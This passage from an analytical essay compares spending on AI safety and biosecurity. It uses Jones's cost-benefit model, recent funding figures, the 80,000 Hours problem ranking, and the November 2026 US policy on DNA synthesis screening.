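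US agencies value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that price, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. The right budget also depends on how much the money achieves. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = e × risk × value of life,

where e is again tractability and the value of life is measured in years of average consumption. With a tractability of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption, the answer is about 1.8% of GDP.

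The fuller version of the model assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone at the end of a ten-year period. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. Under these assumptions, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best share averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in about two thirds of the runs. In the rest it was almost always zero, because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. These results ignore future generations. Including one generation as large as the present population raised the average to 18.4% and cut the proportion of runs where the best share was zero to 15%.

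Gilson (2026) puts 1% of GDP at more than $310 billion a year and quotes Jones as saying that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The 8.1% is an average of the best answers to 10 million different problems, so it isn't necessarily the best answer for someone who doesn't know which problem is the real one. Some of those answers are zero. By Jones's approximation, with the other inputs at their usual values, the best budget is zero once the ten-year risk falls below about a third of 1%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, so the model's best budget for someone with that view is probably zero. That seems too low, because in the model the first billion dollars is hardly more useful than the tenth, whereas real funders can start with the most promising projects.

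By the same yardstick, removing a 1% to 3% yearly chance of another COVID-19, with a mortality risk of 0.3%, is worth $300 to $900 per American per year, or about 0.4% to 1% of GDP. Removing Jones's 1% risk from AI, spread over ten years, is worth $10,000 per person per year, or 12% of GDP. On these inputs, removing the AI risk is worth at least ten times as much. But even $300 per person comes to about $100 billion a year nationally, and 80,000 Hours puts US spending on biodefence at $27 billion in 2026. No budget can remove either risk entirely, so these amounts are upper limits.

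### How much people spend now

Spending on AI safety has grown very quickly from almost nothing. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites Ord's estimate that the world spent $10 million to $50 million on reducing AI risk in 2020. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is now by far the largest donor in the field, and Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* gives these totals for its grants:

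| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion expected | over $150 million by September |

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors. Its figures add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some money counted twice when one fund gives to another. The 2026 total includes $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, whose programme also covers defences against biological threats. It excludes governments' and AI companies' own spending on safety.

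How much is spent on pandemics depends on how narrowly one defines the work. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate of about $130 billion a year for preventing and mitigating disease outbreaks worldwide. According to its *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, probably less than $10 billion goes towards reducing the chance of the worst pandemics, and philanthropy contributes about $1 billion to pandemic prevention. The organisation's list of problems puts funding for preventing engineered pandemics at $1 billion to $2 billion.

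Philanthropic spending on AI safety is therefore now about as large as all spending on engineered pandemics. Another $100 million would raise the AI total by about 5%, the engineered pandemic total by 5% to 10%, and the total for disease outbreaks by less than 0.1%. In 2020, the same sum would have at least tripled spending on AI risk. Spending on AI safety is still far below Jones's $310 billion, but AI safety is no longer far more neglected than engineered pandemics.

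The formula can combine these amounts with death estimates from earlier research. For natural pandemics, the table uses estimates from the simulation by Madhav and colleagues. For AI, it spreads the tournament's extinction forecasts evenly over the 78 years to 2100 and assumes a population of 8 billion.

| Problem | Expected deaths per year | Yearly spending | Expected deaths per $1 million spent |
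|---|---|---|---|
| Natural respiratory pandemics | 2.5 million | $130 billion | 19 |
| Only those that kill over 50 million | 1.7 million | $10 billion | 170 |
| AI extinction, superforecasters | 390,000 | $1.85 billion | 210 |
| AI extinction, AI experts | 3.1 million | $1.85 billion | 1,700 |

Multiplying the last column by tractability gives the number of deaths that the next $1 million would prevent. If tractability were 0.1 in every row, for example, the result would be about 2 deaths in the first row and 170 in the last.

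The table is rough. If companies and governments brought total spending on AI safety to $5 billion, the last two figures would fall to about 80 and 620. The pandemic rows depend on a simulation that critics think exaggerates the worst cases, and they leave out accidents and attacks. The table still shows why general pandemic work and work on the worst pandemics can deserve very different priority, and why the choice of forecasters matters so much.

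### Why 80,000 Hours ranks AI first

80,000 Hours, a careers charity, ranks the world's most pressing problems by where one more worker would do the most good. In the version Small Wars Journal (2026) reproduced in January, power-seeking AI systems came first, extreme concentration of power second and engineered pandemics third. The charity's *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) reports that AI has been at the top since 2016, and adds several other AI problems to the original worry about misaligned systems.

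The organisation considers pandemics "somewhat less pressing" than AI, but probably not massively so. It believes AI is more likely than biology to cause an existential catastrophe, though it acknowledges that the danger from AI is more speculative. It thinks biosecurity is more tractable, because the field is better established and experts agree more about what to do. It also considers AI more neglected. Fewer than 10,000 people work on reducing AI risks, and only about 1,000 of them work on alignment and control (giving AI systems the right goals, or restraining them if they have the wrong ones).

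The ranking depends on values and on when powerful AI arrives, as 80,000 Hours acknowledges. A person who gives no special weight to future generations, extinction, animals or the prospect of transformative AI might put global health first. Someone who cares only about people alive today but expects artificial general intelligence by 2030 could still put AI and pandemics at the top.

There are two reasons not to put too much weight on the exact order. First, the organisation decided in April 2025 to concentrate on the transition to advanced AI, and it warns that its views on unrelated problems may become out of date. Second, the growth in AI safety funding weakens one of its reasons for ranking AI above pandemics, at least for donors. It may weaken that reason less for workers, because Coefficient Giving reports having more promising projects than people to work on them. Personal fit can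 matter more than either consideration, so a virologist who would be a mediocre AI researcher should probably stay in virology.

### Which risks each measure covers

A ranking of problems can mislead when one intervention helps with several of them. In this table, "AI-enabled attack" means an attack that would have been impossible or less harmful without AI.

| Measure | Natural pandemic | Laboratory accident | Attack without AI | AI-enabled attack | Loss of control |
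|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease surveillance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if disease is involved |
| Protective equipment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if disease is involved |
| Vaccines and treatments | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if disease is involved |
| Synthesis screening | No | Hardly | Yes | Yes | Only if disease is involved |
| Safeguards on AI models | No | No | No | Yes | Hardly |
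| Alignment research | No | No | No | Hardly | Yes |

"Yes" means that a measure can help, though it may not be enough. Vaccines usually protect against particular pathogens and take time to develop. Protective equipment works against almost any pathogen, but only if people have it when an outbreak begins. 80,000 Hours describes reusable respirators that cost less than $50, filter out about 99% of particles and last more than ten years in storage. Researchers at Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit, estimated that stockpiling enough of them for the world's essential workers would cost around $50 billion over 20 years.

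That is $2.5 billion a year. If the stockpile cut deaths from natural pandemics by 2%, an invented figure, it would save about 50,000 lives a year on average, at $50,000 each. Lone attackers add roughly the same average number of deaths a year in Righetti's AI scenario. Model safeguards that prevented all of those deaths would therefore save about as many lives as a 2% cut in deaths from natural pandemics.

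Safeguards could still be good value, because they might cost far less. Safeguards that prevented half of the added deaths would be at least as cost-effective as the stockpile if they cost no more than $1.25 billion a year, including the cost of any medical research they delayed. But the benefit could be much smaller, because Righetti's scenario assumes a gain in ability that no laboratory trial has shown.

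The measures also draw on different budgets. AI companies pay for safeguards on their own models, while governments pay for most stockpiles and disease surveillance, so weakening a model's safeguards wouldn't free up money for respirators. Comparing the two risks is most useful to donors and governments, which can fund either kind of work, and to people choosing a career.

### Synthesis screening in late 2026

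On 5 November 2026, the US government issued a national policy on DNA synthesis screening. Federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reporting from an article in *Science*). The suppliers must check who their customers are and screen orders for sequences of concern. The policy takes effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027.

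Until then, screening in the United States had been voluntary. President Biden's 2023 order on AI would have imposed a similar rule from 2025, but President Trump rescinded the order, Transformer reported. Trump issued a replacement order that would also have covered researchers without federal funding, but the deadline for a new framework passed without one.

The November policy is a condition of federal funding, so it applies only to those who receive that funding. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress can close the gap and that suitable legal text already exists. But Raj Panjabi, formerly the White House's top biosecurity official, wrote in October that a bipartisan Senate bill had not moved since January (Panjabi 2026, *I served as the White House’s top biosecurity official*).

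Other countries are working on their own rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) compares efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want American customers. The biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030 (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). It also wants 90% of suppliers to recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests, while keeping access cheap and easy for legitimate customers.

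The experts in the 2025 survey expected mandatory screening and strong model safeguards together to remove most of the added risk in one AI scenario. The new American policy is much narrower than the one they considered. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress, according to 王, but wasn't sure the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which has to do much of the work, would get enough funding. Paying to carry out an existing policy could be unusually good value, since the political work is done.

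### Biosecurity first, AI first, or both

Some biosecurity researchers would start with general defences. Manheim told Transformer that most of what people should do to reduce biological risk has "nothing to do with AI". Batalis agreed, saying that fixing basic gaps in biosecurity would give "the most bang for our buck". If the aim is to reduce expected deaths, they have a good case, because general defences also work against natural pandemics.

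However, both were discussing biological risk, so their argument doesn't show that pandemics deserve more money than loss of control over AI. They also don't reject measures aimed at AI. Manheim suggested that companies leave the microbiology of infectious diseases out of chatbots' training data, and thought this was probably worth the loss to research.

The case for putting AI first usually rests on extinction or urgency. Natural pandemics matter very little for extinction, so the relevant comparison is between AI and engineered pathogens, which now receive similar amounts of money. The tournament's superforecasters thought AI was 38 times as likely as engineered pathogens to cause extinction. At current spending, work on pathogens would have to be roughly 20 to 40 times as tractable to be the better choice. The experts thought AI was only about three times as likely to cause extinction,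 so by their estimates work on pathogens would need to be about 1.6 to 3.2 times as tractable, which is easy to believe because its solutions are better understood. Someone who cares only about extinction and trusts the experts could therefore reasonably choose either.

The two groups' roles reverse when we count deaths instead of extinctions. Work on the worst natural pandemics needs to be about 1.2 times as tractable as AI safety to save more lives per dollar using the superforecasters' figures, and about ten times as tractable using the AI experts' figures. These extinction estimates are disputed, so the calculation is more useful for identifying what people disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

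Urgency is a separate argument. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and says organisations need time to hire and plan, so money is worth more to them today than in two years. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, similarly warns of predictions that over the next few years models will become able to help develop catastrophic biological weapons or to undermine human oversight.

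Suppose, with invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 30% chance of arriving within three years, that alignment research is useless afterwards, and that the chance of a severe pandemic is 2% a year. Delaying a research grant by three years would then have a 30% chance of wasting it. If a stockpile of respirators were delayed for as long, there would be about a 6% chance that people needed it before it was ready. A funder who considered the two equally valuable should pay for the research first.

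The argument weakens if early research achieves less than later research. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest once researchers can study a system close to superintelligence. Biosecurity may have a deadline too. If Dickens is right that AI will soon speed up dangerous biology, the chance of needing the respirators during the delay would be well above 6%. Deadlines are therefore a reason to start alignment research early, but they don't justify postponing all biosecurity work.

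Other funders support both fields, though rarely equally. Coefficient Giving's figures for 2026 imply roughly $7 for AI safety for every $1 for biosecurity. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* found that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large donor, gave 86% of its money to AI and 7% to biosecurity. The two fields also increasingly overlap. *Coefficient Giving is seeking proposals for biosecurity* names AI as one reason that biological risk may rise, and *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* lists clean air, protective equipment, and safeguards for AI and biotechnology among the things the same call would fund.

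Dividing money between AI and biosecurity makes sense for a large funder because returns diminish as spending grows, and because nobody knows how large or how tractable the risks are. It makes less sense for an individual with one career or a small donation, who can look at how others have divided their effort and fill the largest gap. 80,000 Hours recommends this approach, which compares the world's present "portfolio" with the ideal one. A funder that divides its money still has to justify the proportions, and a 7:1 split needs as much justification as giving everything to AI or to biosecurity.

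The split should change with new evidence, and it would help to decide in advance what evidence would change it. Panjabi describes getting a call from the White House Situation Room in 2023 about an H5N1 bird flu infection that had killed a girl in Cambodia. He advised against alerting the president, because officials had already agreed that sustained spread between people would signal an emergency. He wants similar triggers for AI, each with an agreed response. One would be evidence that someone without advanced training had used AI to solve laboratory problems that used to need an expert's judgment. Another would be proof that AI had greatly reduced the need for hands-on experience, in which case he would expand screening by DNA suppliers and automated laboratories. A donor could set similar triggers for a budget, for example by promising more for biosecurity if a repeat of Active Site's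 trial found a large uplift.
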